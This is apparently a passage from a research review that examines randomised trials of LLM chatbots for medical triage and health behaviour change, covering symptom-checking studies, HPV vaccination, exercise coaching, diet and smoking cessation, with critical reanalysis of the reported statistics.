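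Kopka and colleagues also conclude that people often made up for the tools' mistakes by ignoring incorrect advice, but the published counts cannot all be right. They include 170 people who began with a wrong answer and got correct advice from Ada, although only 141 people in the Ada group began with a wrong answer. For ChatGPT, the paper gives 38 out of 52 as 57%, when it is 73%. These errors probably don't affect the main accuracy figures, because those are consistent with one another.

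### Why ChatGPT's advice made people more cautious

The same researchers interviewed 24 other people, mostly their own friends, relatives and acquaintances, who thought aloud while using ChatGPT or Ada. The interviews suggest why people gained less from ChatGPT.

People who felt sure of their first judgement saw little reason to change it. This fits the trial, in which 73% of the Ada group and 83% of the ChatGPT group kept their original decision.

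Several interviewees found ChatGPT's answers too general. One described symptoms in detail and was told to make an appointment soon if they were new or getting worse, advice that the person thought belonged in a printed guide. Others trusted Ada more because it was an approved medical device, and doubted that ChatGPT's training data were reliable.

Ada and ChatGPT may have differed most in how they presented uncertainty. One user saw in Ada that 4 in 100 people with those symptoms had a broken ankle, and so chose the most likely explanation instead. ChatGPT listed serious diseases without indicating how rare they were. An interviewee who had been fairly sure a case was not urgent felt "so confused now" after ChatGPT listed the worst possibilities first. When people couldn't reconcile the advice with what they already believed, they tended to leave the problem to a doctor.

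The trial data show the same tendency. Of the 50 people who changed their decision after reading ChatGPT's advice, 39 chose more urgent care. Of the 80 who changed it after seeing Ada's, 48 chose less urgent care.

This explanation is plausible, but the trial did not test it. Ada and ChatGPT differed in accuracy as well as presentation, and Kopka and colleagues don't report how often ChatGPT's advice was correct or which version they used. Researchers could test the explanation by showing every participant the same ChatGPT answer and adding probabilities for a randomly chosen half.

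### The Oxford trial

In February 2026, *Nature Medicine* published a larger University of Oxford trial in which people did talk to the chatbots. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) reports that the 1,298 participants were chosen to match the demographics of UK adults.

Doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to life-threatening bleeding on the brain, according to Reuters (2026). Each mixed useful details with irrelevant ones. In one, described in VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, a 20-year-old engineering student gets a terrible headache on a night out. It hurts him to look down, which is an important clue. He also drinks regularly and has just finished stressful exams, which might lead someone to wrongly blame a hangover or stress. A panel of physicians agreed unanimously on which conditions were relevant to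 each scenario and what the person should do.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used an LLM: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which can look up information on the web. The fourth group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was a search engine. Everyone then said what they thought was wrong and chose a level of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. The researchers also gave the same scenarios directly to the models.

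The table combines figures from VentureBeat and heise online's *ChatGPT as a doctor replacement*.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using a model | At most 34.5% | At most 44.2% |
| People using other sources | 47.0% | About 43% |

The models alone named a relevant condition almost every time, but people using them did so in only about a third of cases, at least 12.5 percentage points less often than the control group. VentureBeat says the control group was 76% more likely to identify a relevant condition, but that figure appears to be a ratio of odds, not probabilities. The control group's rate of 47.0% is about 36% higher than the chatbot users' 34.5%.

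Choosing the right level of care matters more than naming the condition, because a person who goes to hospital in time doesn't need to have guessed the diagnosis. People with and without an LLM did about equally well at choosing the level of care, though the trial can't rule out a small difference. If the groups were equal in size and each person judged one scenario, the margin of error for the difference between all the LLM users and the control group would be about 6 percentage points either way. It would be smaller if each person judged several scenarios.

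Even when given the full scenario, the models chose the right level of care only 56.3% of the time. Perfect communication between people and the models would therefore have raised people's accuracy by about 13 percentage points over the control group, whereas it could have doubled their success at naming the condition.

Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the trial, warned that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous". Some of the conversations support her warning, but people using other sources chose the wrong level of care about as often as those using LLMs, so the trial does not show that consulting an LLM is more dangerous than searching the web. The trial also did not compare LLMs with doctors. Payne, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *AI in primary care*, say the results show that chatbots are not ready to replace doctors, which may well be right but needs other evidence.

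Payne and colleagues also note that people in every group tended to underestimate how serious the scenarios were. In the German trial, most mistakes were overestimates. The choice of cases could explain the difference, because people have more chances to underestimate when more of the cases are serious. Only about two of the 27 German vignettes were emergencies and about 11 were suitable for care at home, so most of the possible mistakes were overestimates.

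### What went wrong in the conversations

The transcripts show that information was lost at two points. When the three models read the scenarios directly, they suggested at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average, but GPT-4o did so in only 65.7% of its conversations with participants. This drop of about 29 percentage points occurred while people were describing the case and the model was interpreting it. At most 34.5% of people's final answers included a relevant condition, a further drop of at least 31 points from what the model had suggested.

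Some participants left out important details. One, whose scenario described gallstones, told Command R+ about severe stomach pains that lasted up to an hour, caused vomiting and seemed to follow a takeaway meal. The participant didn't say exactly where the pain was, which a doctor would have asked, or how often it came. The reply suggested indigestion, and the participant gave that as the answer.

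The models could also give very different advice in response to similar descriptions. Science News describes two people who told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, all signs of bleeding around the brain. One said that the "worst headache ever" had come on suddenly, and GPT-4o correctly advised getting medical help at once. The other called it a "terrible headache", and GPT-4o suggested that it might be a migraine and recommended rest in a dark room, advice that could be fatal.

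Unlike the first person, the second apparently didn't mention that the headache began suddenly, which doctors treat as a warning sign. GPT-4o's reply was a reasonable guess given what it had been told, but it should have asked how quickly the headache began.

Even when a model named the right condition, people often left it out of their answer. The models frequently mixed good suggestions with bad ones, and someone without medical knowledge has no reliable way to tell them apart. The German interviewees had the same trouble with lists of diseases that didn't show how likely each one was.

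The transcripts show where information was lost, but not which change would have prevented it. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, the researchers looked closely at 30 cases. Thirty cases are enough to find common problems but too few to measure how much each contributed.

Ute Schmid, a computer scientist at the University of Bamberg, told heise online that it was somewhat misleading to call the models better on their own, because people with expertise had probably written those queries. The doctors who wrote the scenarios had indeed already picked out the important symptoms, so the 94.9% partly reflects their work and is best read as the most a model could achieve with a complete description. The comparison between LLM users and the control group doesn't depend on that figure, and it is the stronger evidence that the chatbots failed to help.

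### Why simulated patients did better than people

The Oxford team also ran the same scenarios with an LLM playing the patient in place of the human participants. They told the LLM to use simple language, keep its messages short and add no symptoms or medical knowledge of its own. This simulated patient then talked to the same three models and gave a final answer.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, compared with 94.9% for the models alone, so the simulation captured some of what is lost in conversation. But the simulated patients still scored at least 26 percentage points above real users. A developer who saw only the simulation would also have drawn the wrong conclusion about whether the chatbots helped, because the simulated patients scored higher than the control group's 47.0%, while the real users scored lower.

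The most likely reason is that a simulated patient is much better than a person at both describing symptoms and interpreting the chatbot's reply. It has the whole scenario in its input throughout the conversation, so it is less likely to leave out details such as where the pain is. Even when told not to use medical knowledge, an LLM may still partly rely on it to select which symptoms to mention. It can also pick the right condition out of a long reply more reliably than a tired or hurried person can.

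Simulated patients also phrase things in ways that other LLMs handle well, whereas real people give information in pieces, in their own words and sometimes in a misleading order. Developers could make simulated patients vaguer and more forgetful until their scores matched those of real people, but they would need a trial with real people to know what scores to match.

Exam questions were no better at predicting how the models would perform with users. According to heise online, the models scored higher on multiple-choice medical questions than they did with users in 26 of 30 comparisons, and a model could score over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

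### LLMs against search engines

The Oxford control group could use anything, and most used a search engine. Two other trials assigned everyone in the comparison group to a search engine, which gives a clearer test of chatbots against search engines.

In *Assessing the Capability of Large Language Models for Navigation*, Simmich, Ross and Russell (2025) asked 97 adults in Queensland, Australia, to find health services for people in rural and regional areas. They randomly assigned 47 people to use Microsoft Copilot, an LLM connected to a search engine, and 50 to use ordinary Google search. In the tasks, the person needing help already knew what kind of help they needed. In one, a man who uses a wheelchair wants to know whether he can get help with travel costs and, because he struggles with English, which number to call.

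Overall accuracy was 68.2% with Copilot and 65.9% with Google. Copilot was clearly better on two of the eight tasks. In one, 84% of people using Copilot named the service that handles applications for aged care, compared with 58% using Google. In the other, people using Copilot correctly listed 4.67 of the 6 conditions for the travel allowance on average, compared with 3.43 with Google.

Copilot users seemed to do worse than Google users on tasks that needed an exact detail. Of the Copilot users, 64% gave a correct phone number for the man in the wheelchair, compared with 79% of Google users, and 53% found the right mental health centre, compared with 69%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and both results are compatible with anything from a large disadvantage for Copilot to a small advantage.

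The scoring also favoured longer answers, since the researchers gave points for correct information but took none away for mistakes. The typical Copilot answer was more than twice as long as the typical Google one, and Copilot users may have listed more correct conditions partly because they could easily copy a long passage. However, Simmich and colleagues used a free version because they could not give everyone a subscription, and in their tests the paid tools were substantially more accurate.

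In a much larger trial in China, researchers from Huazhong University of Science and Technology randomly assigned 6,360 adults to a search engine or to the v3 or r1 version of DeepSeek, a Chinese LLM, according to ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*. The trial ran from 27 April to 1 July 2025, according to AI Analytics' copy of the same record.

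Each participant read one of 48 vignettes, named up to three possible causes and chose among immediate care, a doctor within a day, a doctor within a week and care at home. They then used their assigned tool and answered again. Syfrah adds that each level of care had 12 vignettes, so someone who always chose a doctor would score much lower than in the German trial. The researchers also gave the vignettes to four models working alone and to 33 experienced physicians.

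This design combines the best features of the two earlier trials by recording what people thought beforehand, as the German trial did, and letting them hold their own conversations, as the Oxford trial did. With about 3,180 people in each group, it could measure a difference in accuracy to within about 2.5 percentage points.

However, the rules for excluding people could distort the result. The researchers planned to drop anyone who finished in less than 360 seconds with DeepSeek or less than 180 seconds with a search engine. Different limits make sense because conversations take longer, but they could remove more careless people from one group than the other. The researchers also planned to exclude people who answered "don't know", even though a tool that leaves users with no idea what is wrong should be marked down for it.

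No results from the Chinese trial have been found, although it finished more than a year ago. Because the trial was so large, its missing results are the most important gap in the evidence on triage.

### Invented cases and real symptoms

All of these trials asked people to act on somebody else's problem, described in a vignette. A person with a real stomach ache can say exactly where it hurts, but a participant can't answer a question that the vignette doesn't cover. Real patients also have more reason to read the reply carefully than volunteers earning a small fee. The trials may therefore understate how much an LLM can help someone who is ill.

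But being ill can also make it harder to talk to a chatbot. Nathalie Volkheimer, a user experience specialist at the University of North Carolina, told VentureBeat that someone in blinding pain would not write great prompts. She added that patients leave things out because they don't know what is relevant, and that some lie out of embarrassment.

The objection is stronger against the absolute figures than against the comparisons, because the Oxford control group worked from the same scenarios as the LLM users and any difficulty in playing a patient affected both groups. It may have affected LLM users more, though, because they had to describe the case in a conversation, while control participants could type a few words into a search engine and read the results.

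Testing people with real symptoms avoids the problem. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) did this in *SymptomAI*, a Google study. Between June 2025 and April 2026, they invited US users of the Fitbit health app to discuss their own symptoms with a chatbot built on Gemini, Google's LLM. They randomly assigned each participant to one of five versions of the chatbot, and 13,917 people completed a conversation.

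The basic version worked like an ordinary chatbot and left users to decide what to mention. The other four asked questions before giving a final list of possible conditions. Two used the questions that medical students learn to ask, such as when the problem started and what makes it worse, and the other two generated their own.

The researchers counted a chatbot as correct if its five suggestions included the diagnosis that the participant said they had received from a health professional. The two versions that asked standard questions were correct 77.5% of the time, and the two that chose their own questions were correct 72.1% of the time, a difference that was not statistically significant. All four did significantly better than the basic version.

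Breda and colleagues report an average advantage of 27.57% over the basic version, but don't make clear whether this means percentage points or a relative increase. The basic version's accuracy would be about 47% if they mean percentage points, or 59% if they mean a relative increase. Either way, asking questions had a large benefit, which fits the Oxford transcripts, where people left out details that nobody had asked for.

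This result is less certain than the size of the study suggests. About 40,000 people enrolled, but only 1,228 reported a usable diagnosis, about 9% of those who completed a conversation. People may also have been more likely to give up on some versions than on others. Some participants had already seen a doctor and could have repeated what the doctor told them, but that would raise the accuracy of every version, so it does not explain why the versions that asked questions did better.

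The researchers also had three family doctors read 517 of the conversations and suggest diagnoses. SymptomAI's lists were correct more often than the doctors', but the doctors could not ask their own questions or examine anyone.

The study had no group without AI, so it can't show whether any version was better than a search engine. Its biggest limitation for users is that it scored the chatbot's list rather than their decisions. In the Oxford trial, about half of the loss in accuracy came after the model had named the right condition, so a chatbot that asks better questions would not necessarily prevent that loss.

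People do seem to like chatbots that ask them questions. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, another Google team, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025), had 130 people discuss their own health questions with two chatbots in random order. One was Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the other was a version of it designed to ask for more information. Participants found the second more helpful and better suited to their situation. It also showed its current best answer in a separate column, so the layout may account for part of the preference. The researchers did not check whether its answers were more accurate.

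### Models that have since been replaced

GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+ were among the best models available when the Oxford trial took place in late 2024. Much stronger models have since replaced them, which is a good reason not to apply the 34.5% figure to a current chatbot. But a current chatbot might not do much better, because the older models already recognised the condition in 94.9% of scenarios and so had little room to improve in medical knowledge. Their weaknesses were in asking the right questions and making the answer clear, and a newer model might do both better.

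There was more room for improvement in choosing the level of care. But *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice* (Kopka, He and Feufel, 2026) compared 22 ChatGPT models on 45 vignettes and found no overall improvement. The most accurate, o1-mini, scored 74%. Models designed to reason before answering had become better at recognising when people could look after themselves, the cases on which ChatGPT had misled people in the German trial. The study was published in February 2026, so it does not cover models released since, and it tested the models without people using them.

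Changing a chatbot's instructions may also help. *SymptomAI* is the best evidence of this so far, although it used an older model, Gemini 2.0 Flash. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) describes a smaller demonstration that tested models chosen to resemble ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, each with and without a short instruction about the start of a consultation. It uses the term "preformulation gap" for what is missing when a test begins with a neatly written case instead of a patient's first message.

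No known randomised trial has had members of the public use a model from 2026 to decide where to seek care. The newest study with patients had no comparison group. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that 98 patients at a Boston clinic talked to a chatbot up to five days before an appointment, and that its suggestions matched the eventual diagnosis in more than half of cases. Doctors watched every conversation. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that they never had to stop one for safety reasons but corrected or added to as many as six. It also notes that Google's parent company funded the work. All the patients had already decided to see a doctor, so the study could not test whether the chatbot would have helped them decide.

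## Changing behaviour: vaccination, exercise, diet and smoking

Developers hope that chatbots can help people get their children vaccinated, exercise every week and give up smoking. In a large Chinese trial, parents given an LLM chatbot were more likely to book or get a vaccination for their daughters than parents who received usual care. But LLMs did no better than cheaper help, such as official vaccine information or the same exercise app without an LLM. For diet, weight and smoking, most of the evidence on LLMs comes from pilots, tests of written messages and trials that have not yet reported results.

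### From intention to measured behaviour

The outcomes in these trials range from intentions, to self-reported behaviour, to behaviour that researchers can check.

| Outcome | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Intention | A parent's stated chance of having a child vaccinated within a year | Many people never do what they intend |
| Reported behaviour | A smoker's statement that they have not smoked for 30 days | People forget, or give the answer they think researchers want |
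| Measured behaviour | Vaccination records, step counts, body weight, breath or saliva tests | Harder to collect, and still incomplete |

In the GPT-4o trial, 75.6% of people said they had followed the chatbot's advice, but this is weaker evidence than measured behaviour because nobody checked. Measurements also have limits. A watch counts steps only while someone wears it. A breath test for carbon monoxide detects smoking over roughly the past day. A saliva test for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine, can detect smoking over several days, but nicotine patches can also trigger a positive result.

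Effects are often largest on intentions, smaller on reported behaviour and smallest on behaviour confirmed by a test. Enthusiasm fades, and people who still intend to act may find that the clinic has no appointments or the craving is too strong. People who know they received help may also feel they ought to report success, which inflates the effect on reported behaviour but not on the results of a saliva test.

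Misreported smoking exaggerates an effect only if one group misreports more than the other. Luk, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile Chat Messaging for Smoking Relapse Prevention*, tested support from live counsellors and a chatbot in people who had recently quit smoking. In the group that received the support, 65.6% said they had not smoked in the past week, compared with 54.7% of the control group. Chemical tests confirmed abstinence in 45.9% and 35.5%. The confirmed rates were both about 20 percentage points lower than the reported ones, but the difference between the groups hardly changed, from 10.9 points to 10.4. Because counsellors took part, the trial can't show what a chatbot would achieve alone.

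An effect can also seem to disappear when it is only harder to detect. Almost anyone's intention to vaccinate can shift by a few points on a 100-point scale, but perhaps one child in twenty will get a particular vaccine in a given month. Trials need far more participants to detect a change in such an uncommon outcome.

### A chatbot against official vaccine information

In *Brief Large Language Model–Based Chatbot Conversations and Parental Intentions for HPV Vaccination*, Sehgal, Rai and colleagues (2025) tested whether an LLM could persuade reluctant parents to have their children vaccinated against human papillomavirus (HPV), which causes nearly all cervical cancers. In March and April 2025, they recruited 1,297 parents in the United States, Britain and Canada who had a child of vaccination age who, as far as they knew, had not had the vaccine. On average, parents put the chance of vaccinating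 the child within a year at 27 out of 100.

The researchers randomly assigned parents to one of four groups. One group received no message, and another spent at least three minutes reading information from their own country's health authorities. The other two groups talked to GPT-4o for at least three minutes. The researchers had instructed it to encourage vaccination and had given it each parent's main reason for not having vaccinated the child. In one group it replied in its standard style, and in the other it used no more than three conversational sentences at a time. GPT-4o wrote every reply, without scripts or extra training.

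The table shows differences in the stated chance of vaccinating, in points out of 100, with 95% confidence intervals.

| | Immediately | After 15 days | After 45 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official information minus no message | 13.5 (9.2 to 17.8) | 6.1 (2.4 to 9.8) | 5.9 (2.1 to 9.7) |
| Standard chatbot minus no message | 12.1 (7.6 to 16.7) | 3.3 (−0.4 to 6.9) | 3.7 (−0.1 to 7.5) |
| Brief chatbot minus no message | 8.4 (4.3 to 12.5) | 3.8 (0.3 to 7.3) | 3.0 (−0.7 to 6.6) |
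| Standard chatbot minus official information | −1.4 (−5.9 to 3.2) | −2.8 (−6.7 to 1.1) | −2.2 (−6.1 to 1.8) |
| Brief chatbot minus official information | −5.1 (−9.4 to −0.7) | −2.3 (−6.1 to 1.5) | −2.9 (−6.8 to 0.9) |

Both chatbots were clearly better than nothing at first, but neither was better than a page of text that health authorities already provide for free. The brief chatbot was significantly worse than that page immediately afterwards.

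One reason may be that parents mostly read when they used the standard chatbot. They typed an average of 63 words and received 821, more than the 589 to 680 words of the official information. The brief chatbot wrote only 373 words, so its users learned less in the same time. Parents rated the standard chatbot as more empathic than the official text and chose to spend over a minute longer with it, but it was no more persuasive.

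Time spent may also explain why an earlier American trial had a different result. According to Sehgal and colleagues, its GPT-4 chatbot raised parents' intentions more than an official brochure did, but parents spent much longer with the chatbot, and the researchers measured intentions only in the same session.

Sehgal and colleagues overstate the contrast when they conclude that the effect of the official information lasted 45 days but the chatbots' effects did not. By then, all three effects had shrunk to less than half their original size, and the official information was not significantly better than either chatbot. The standard chatbot's estimated advantage over no message was still 3.7 points, with an interval that only just includes zero. As in the Rosie pilots, a significant result in one group and a non-significant one in another doesn't show that the groups differ.

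Parents assigned to a chatbot were also more likely to give no final answer on the day (about 19%, compared with 10% of those who received no message), mostly because they opened the survey but did not finish the conversation. The researchers estimated the missing answers from the parents' other data. If the parents with missing answers had gained nothing from the standard chatbot, its immediate effect would fall by a little over 2 points. The chatbot would still do better than no message, but would compare less well with the official information.

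By day 45, 82 parents across the whole trial had reported that their child had been vaccinated. The odds of vaccination were 1.72 times as high with the standard chatbot as with no message (confidence interval 0.89 to 3.31), and 1.57 times as high with the official information (0.82 to 3.03). Neither result was statistically significant. Sehgal and colleagues treat the lack of an effect on vaccination as the most consequential finding, but a trial of this size was almost certain not to find a significant effect.

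Suppose that parents' stated chances were accurate. The 3.7 points that remained after 45 days would then mean 3.7 extra vaccinations per 100 children over a year. If parents spread these evenly over the year, only about 0.5 would happen in the first 45 days. If 7% of children in the control group were vaccinated in that time, the chatbot would raise the figure to 7.5%. For an 80% chance of detecting such a change, the number of parents needed in each group is roughly:

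*n* = 15.7 × 0.07 × 0.93 ÷ 0.005² ≈ 41,000

The trial had about 324 parents, so its vaccination results are compatible with no effect, the tiny effect implied by parents' own estimates, or a much larger one. Parents' reports of vaccination are also hard to interpret, because 12% of parents were unsure at the start whether their child had already been vaccinated. Some of them may have found out about an earlier dose rather than getting their child a new one.

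A conversation may have less influence on actions that take more effort. Sehgal and colleagues mention a trial on bowel cancer screening in which an LLM chatbot made people more willing to do a stool test at home, but not to have a colonoscopy.

### Vaccination records in Chinese schools

Hou, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A vaccine chatbot intervention for parents to improve HPV vaccination uptake*, ran a trial that measured whether parents had their daughters vaccinated. In 2024 they recruited parents of unvaccinated girls, mostly aged 12 to 15, in Shanghai and in urban and rural parts of Anhui Province. Families had to pay for the vaccine themselves, from about $48 a dose for a Chinese product to $183 for the imported one that most parents preferred.

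The researchers ran a cluster randomised trial, randomising 180 school classes instead of individual parents. This reduced the chance that parents in the control group would hear about the chatbot from classmates' families. For two weeks, parents in half the classes could use the chatbot through the messaging app WeChat, and coordinators sent them the link every four days. Parents in the other classes received usual care, meaning whatever vaccine promotion was already under way locally.

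GPT-4 wrote the chatbot's replies, drawing on a library of material that public health experts had checked. The library also covered prices, clinics and how to book. Parents could choose between an "expert", which gave detailed answers with references, and a "nurse", which gave warmer, simpler ones.

| After two weeks | Chatbot (1,294 parents) | Usual care (1,377 parents) |
|---|---|---|
| Daughter vaccinated, according to official records | 17 (1.3%) | 1 (0.1%) |
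| Parent reported a booking | 75 (5.8%) | 24 (1.7%) |
| Vaccinated or booked (primary outcome) | 92 (7.1%) | 25 (1.8%) |
| Parent reported consulting a health professional about the vaccine | 635 (49.1%) | 242 (17.6%) |
| Parent willing to vaccinate | 917 (70.9%) | 937 (68.1%) |

After adjusting for differences between the families, Hou and colleagues estimated that parents with the chatbot were 3.85 times as likely to have vaccinated their daughter or booked an appointment (95% confidence interval 2.48 to 5.97). About three-quarters of the difference came from bookings, which parents reported themselves. The researchers reasonably counted bookings because the preferred vaccine was scarce and families often had to wait six months or more for it. But some parents may cancel while they wait, and the trial ended after two weeks.

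The recorded vaccinations are better evidence, although there were only 18 of them. A split as uneven as 17 to 1 would be very unlikely if the chatbot had made no difference. The difference is 1.2 percentage points, or roughly one extra vaccinated girl for every 80 families. The rough confidence interval of 0.6 to 1.9 points should be somewhat wider because families in the same class tend to be alike.

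Neither parents' willingness to vaccinate nor their confidence in the vaccine improved relative to the control group. This may not contradict the idea that intention comes before action, because about three-quarters of these parents were willing at the start, while most parents in the trial by Sehgal and colleagues were not. Willing parents may need practical help more than persuasion. Users of the Chinese chatbot often asked about cost, availability and booking, as well as side effects, and many went on to consult a health professional.

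It is less clear how much the conversations themselves contributed. Only the chatbot group received a link every four days, and Hou and colleagues acknowledge that these reminders may have raised interest on their own. Most parents used the chatbot only once or twice, typically for about three minutes at a time.

The published counts give another reason for doubt. The researchers could match 1,051 parents in the chatbot group to a real conversation, and 69 of them (6.6%) had vaccinated or booked, which leaves 23 of the 243 unmatched parents (9.5%). If only the conversation mattered, parents who never had one should have vaccinated or booked at about the control group's rate of 1.8%. Some of the 243 may have used the chatbot under different details or through a relative, so this doesn't prove that the reminders raised the rate. But it shows that the trial needed a control group that received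 reminders and a link to booking information, which would have cost very little.

Parents who used the chatbot more than twice were about twice as likely to have vaccinated their daughters or booked an appointment as those who used it less. The chatbot may not have caused this difference, because parents who are already trying to arrange a vaccination have more to ask about. Daughters of parents who chose the nurse were also more likely to have an appointment or a dose, but the same caveat applies.

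About 19% of parents dropped out of each group, so dropout probably did not distort the comparison much. It is less clear that the result would hold elsewhere, for example where schools vaccinate girls for free and parents do not need to find a clinic or make an appointment.

Two other trials in China support the idea that practical help matters. Sehgal and colleagues report that chatbots increased pneumococcal vaccination in one and HIV self-testing in the other. The chatbots were rule-based or hybrid systems rather than LLMs, and health services had built them into their routine procedures.

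### An exercise coach with and without an LLM

*Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) compared an exercise app that used an LLM with a cheaper, otherwise similar version that did not. The team developed the app, also called Bloom, at Stanford University to help people plan exercise and keep to the plan. A garden on the phone's lock screen grows as the user completes planned activities. In the full version, an LLM coach called Beebo discussed goals, drew up and revised weekly plans, summarised progress and wrote notifications. In the control version, users made plans from a menu and received notifications written from templates.

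The researchers recruited 54 adults who owned an iPhone and an Apple Watch, wanted to be more active and had low or moderate activity levels. They gave 26 the full app and 28 the version without an LLM, and followed them for four weeks in May and June 2025. They took the results from the watches, along with data from the previous three months.

The table gives the average daily increase for all participants and the LLM group's change in activity minus the control group's. The intervals are calculated from the published standard errors.

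| Per day | Increase, all participants | LLM minus no LLM (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1,680 | −692 (−1,539 to 155) |
| Minutes of exercise | 13.2 | −2.1 (−11.8 to 7.6) |
| Distance on foot (km) | 0.76 | −0.24 (−0.63 to 0.15) |
| Energy burned (kcal) | 87 | −7 (−68 to 54) |

The group without the LLM did slightly better on all four measures, but none of the differences was statistically significant. Groups this small have an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.76 or larger, unless the earlier data greatly improve precision. Jörke and colleagues say they designed the study to learn about the app and that a proper comparison would need hundreds of people. Even so, the upper end of the interval for steps is an advantage of only about 155 steps a day for the LLM group.

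The control group's lead in daily steps also shrank by about 229 each week, although that trend could easily be due to chance (interval −40 to 498). If it is real, the LLM might help people stay active after their first burst of effort, but the four-week study was too short to establish this.

Every participant had an app, so the increase of 1,680 steps is not evidence that either app worked. Participants had joined because they wanted to exercise more, and the researchers questioned them every week and paid them at least $126. The season may also have contributed, since the comparison period covered late winter and spring while the study ran into June.

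Jörke and colleagues put more weight on changes in attitude. On a five-point scale, participants' belief that their current activity was good for their health rose by 1.2 points with the LLM and 0.8 without it. Their satisfaction with their activity levels rose by 1.4 points with the LLM and 1.0 without it. The researchers suggest that such changes may lead to more exercise in the longer term. This is possible, but they measured many attitudes and deliberately ran no significance tests on them, and participants' confidence in being able to exercise did not change in either group. The abstract also reports greater enjoyment, but the evidence for this comes mainly from the interviews. Enjoyment scores rose by 0.3 points with the LLM and 0.2 without it.

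People who are more satisfied with their activity could feel less urge to do more. Many participants liked that Beebo was gentle and would move or shorten a workout, but one complained that "the AI kind of was talking me out of doing the work". Another said that it accepted whatever goal they proposed and never pushed them further.

People with the LLM spent 5.6 times as long in the app as those without it, and their plans included more kinds of exercise. As in the Limbic trial, greater engagement did not lead to better results. Participants in both Bloom groups said the weekly plans, the garden and the notifications kept them going, and few considered the chatbot the most useful part.

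### Diet and weight

There is much less evidence on LLM chatbots for diet and weight. *Artificial intelligence in obesity management*, a review published in September 2026, concludes that most evaluations of chatbots in this field are small, short, non-randomised or mainly technical. In one of its examples, 31 adults used Paola, a coach based on IBM's Watson software, for 12 weeks. Their diet, activity and body composition appeared to improve, but the study had no control group and did not test a modern LLM.

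Other studies have examined what LLMs write rather than what users do. In *Comparing Large Language Model AI and Human-Generated Coaching Messages*, Huang, Berry and colleagues (2025) compared LLM-written and human-written messages for people trying to lose weight. In *Using Large Language Models to Generate Dietary Feedback Similar to Human Experts*, Dai, Cui and colleagues (2026) used food records and dietitians' comments from a weight management app to test whether an LLM could produce similar feedback. Even if an LLM's message matches a dietitian's, it may not change what people eat.

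*Applications of artificial intelligence in personalized nutrition interventions*, another review from September 2026, describes a randomised trial of a different kind of AI. In this trial, the Personal Diet Study, Popp and colleagues assigned 204 adults with obesity and abnormal blood sugar control to one of two diets for six months. One group used an app whose algorithm predicted how each meal would affect that person's blood sugar and gave the meal a colour-coded score. The other group followed a standard low-fat diet.

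The personalised group lost 3.26% of their body weight and the low-fat group 4.31%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference of 1.05 percentage points ran from 0.40 points in favour of the personalised diet to 2.50 points in favour of the low-fat diet. For someone who weighs 100 kg, the personalised diet could have led to at most about 400 grams more weight loss than the standard low-fat diet. People with the app did not lose more weight even though they recorded what they ate more consistently (54.3% against 41.1%).

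The algorithm was not an LLM, so the trial can't show how well an LLM coach would work. Unlike a meal score, an LLM could discuss why someone eats late at night, for example. But the trial does show that personal advice is not automatically better than good general advice. To test an LLM coach fairly, researchers would need to give the control group a sound standard diet and weigh everyone after at least six months, since many people regain weight they lose in the first few weeks.

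### QuitBot and text messages for smokers

The published trial of QuitBot, *Conversational Chatbot for Cigarette Smoking Cessation* (Bricker, Sullivan and colleagues, 2024), tested a version without an LLM, although QuitBot is often counted among LLM chatbots. The trial recruited participants in 2018 and 2019. The chatbot, presented as a coach called Ellen, held a short prepared conversation with them each day for 42 days. Microsoft software interpreted what users typed, and they could often choose their reply from a menu. Many users complained that Ellen could not answer their questions. After the trial, the team therefore added a library of 11,000 questions and answers, and a version of GPT-3.5 to handle questions outside it.

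The trial is still useful because it compared the chatbot with both another programme and no immediate help. The researchers assigned 200 smokers to QuitBot, 149 to SmokefreeTXT, a free text messaging programme from the US National Cancer Institute, and 55 to wait three months for QuitBot. At three months, 96% of participants answered a survey about whether they had smoked in the past 30 days.

| Had not smoked for 30 days | QuitBot | Text messages |
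|---|---|---|
| Everyone who answered | 59 of 190 (31%) | 50 of 144 (35%) |
| People who completed the programme | 39 of 62 (63%) | 45 of 117 (38%) |
| People who did not complete it | 20 of 128 (16%) | 5 of 27 (19%) |

Of the 54 people on the waiting list, 4 (7%) had quit. QuitBot did much better than the waiting list, though some people on the list may have put off quitting. It did no better than the text messages, and the interval for the difference ran from about 14 percentage points in favour of the texts to 6.5 in favour of QuitBot.

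Among everyone who answered, the quit rate was slightly higher with text messages than with QuitBot. The paper's abstract gives quit rates only for people who completed the programme, 63% with QuitBot against 38.5% with text messages, but completing it meant different things in the two groups. The text messages arrived whether or not anyone replied, so 81% of that group counted as having completed the programme. QuitBot users had to keep holding conversations for six weeks, and only 33% did. People who start smoking again have little reason to keep talking to a coach about quitting, so the QuitBot users who remained were mostly people who were succeeding anyway.

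ClinicalTrials.Veeva's *An innovative conversational agent QuitBot for smoking cessation* lists a much larger later trial, now completed, that compared a smartphone version of QuitBot with the same text messages in 1,647 people. No results from it are known. A trial of that size could measure a difference in quit rates to within about 4.5 percentage points. It would still be a limited test of an LLM, because most of the programme consists of prepared conversations.

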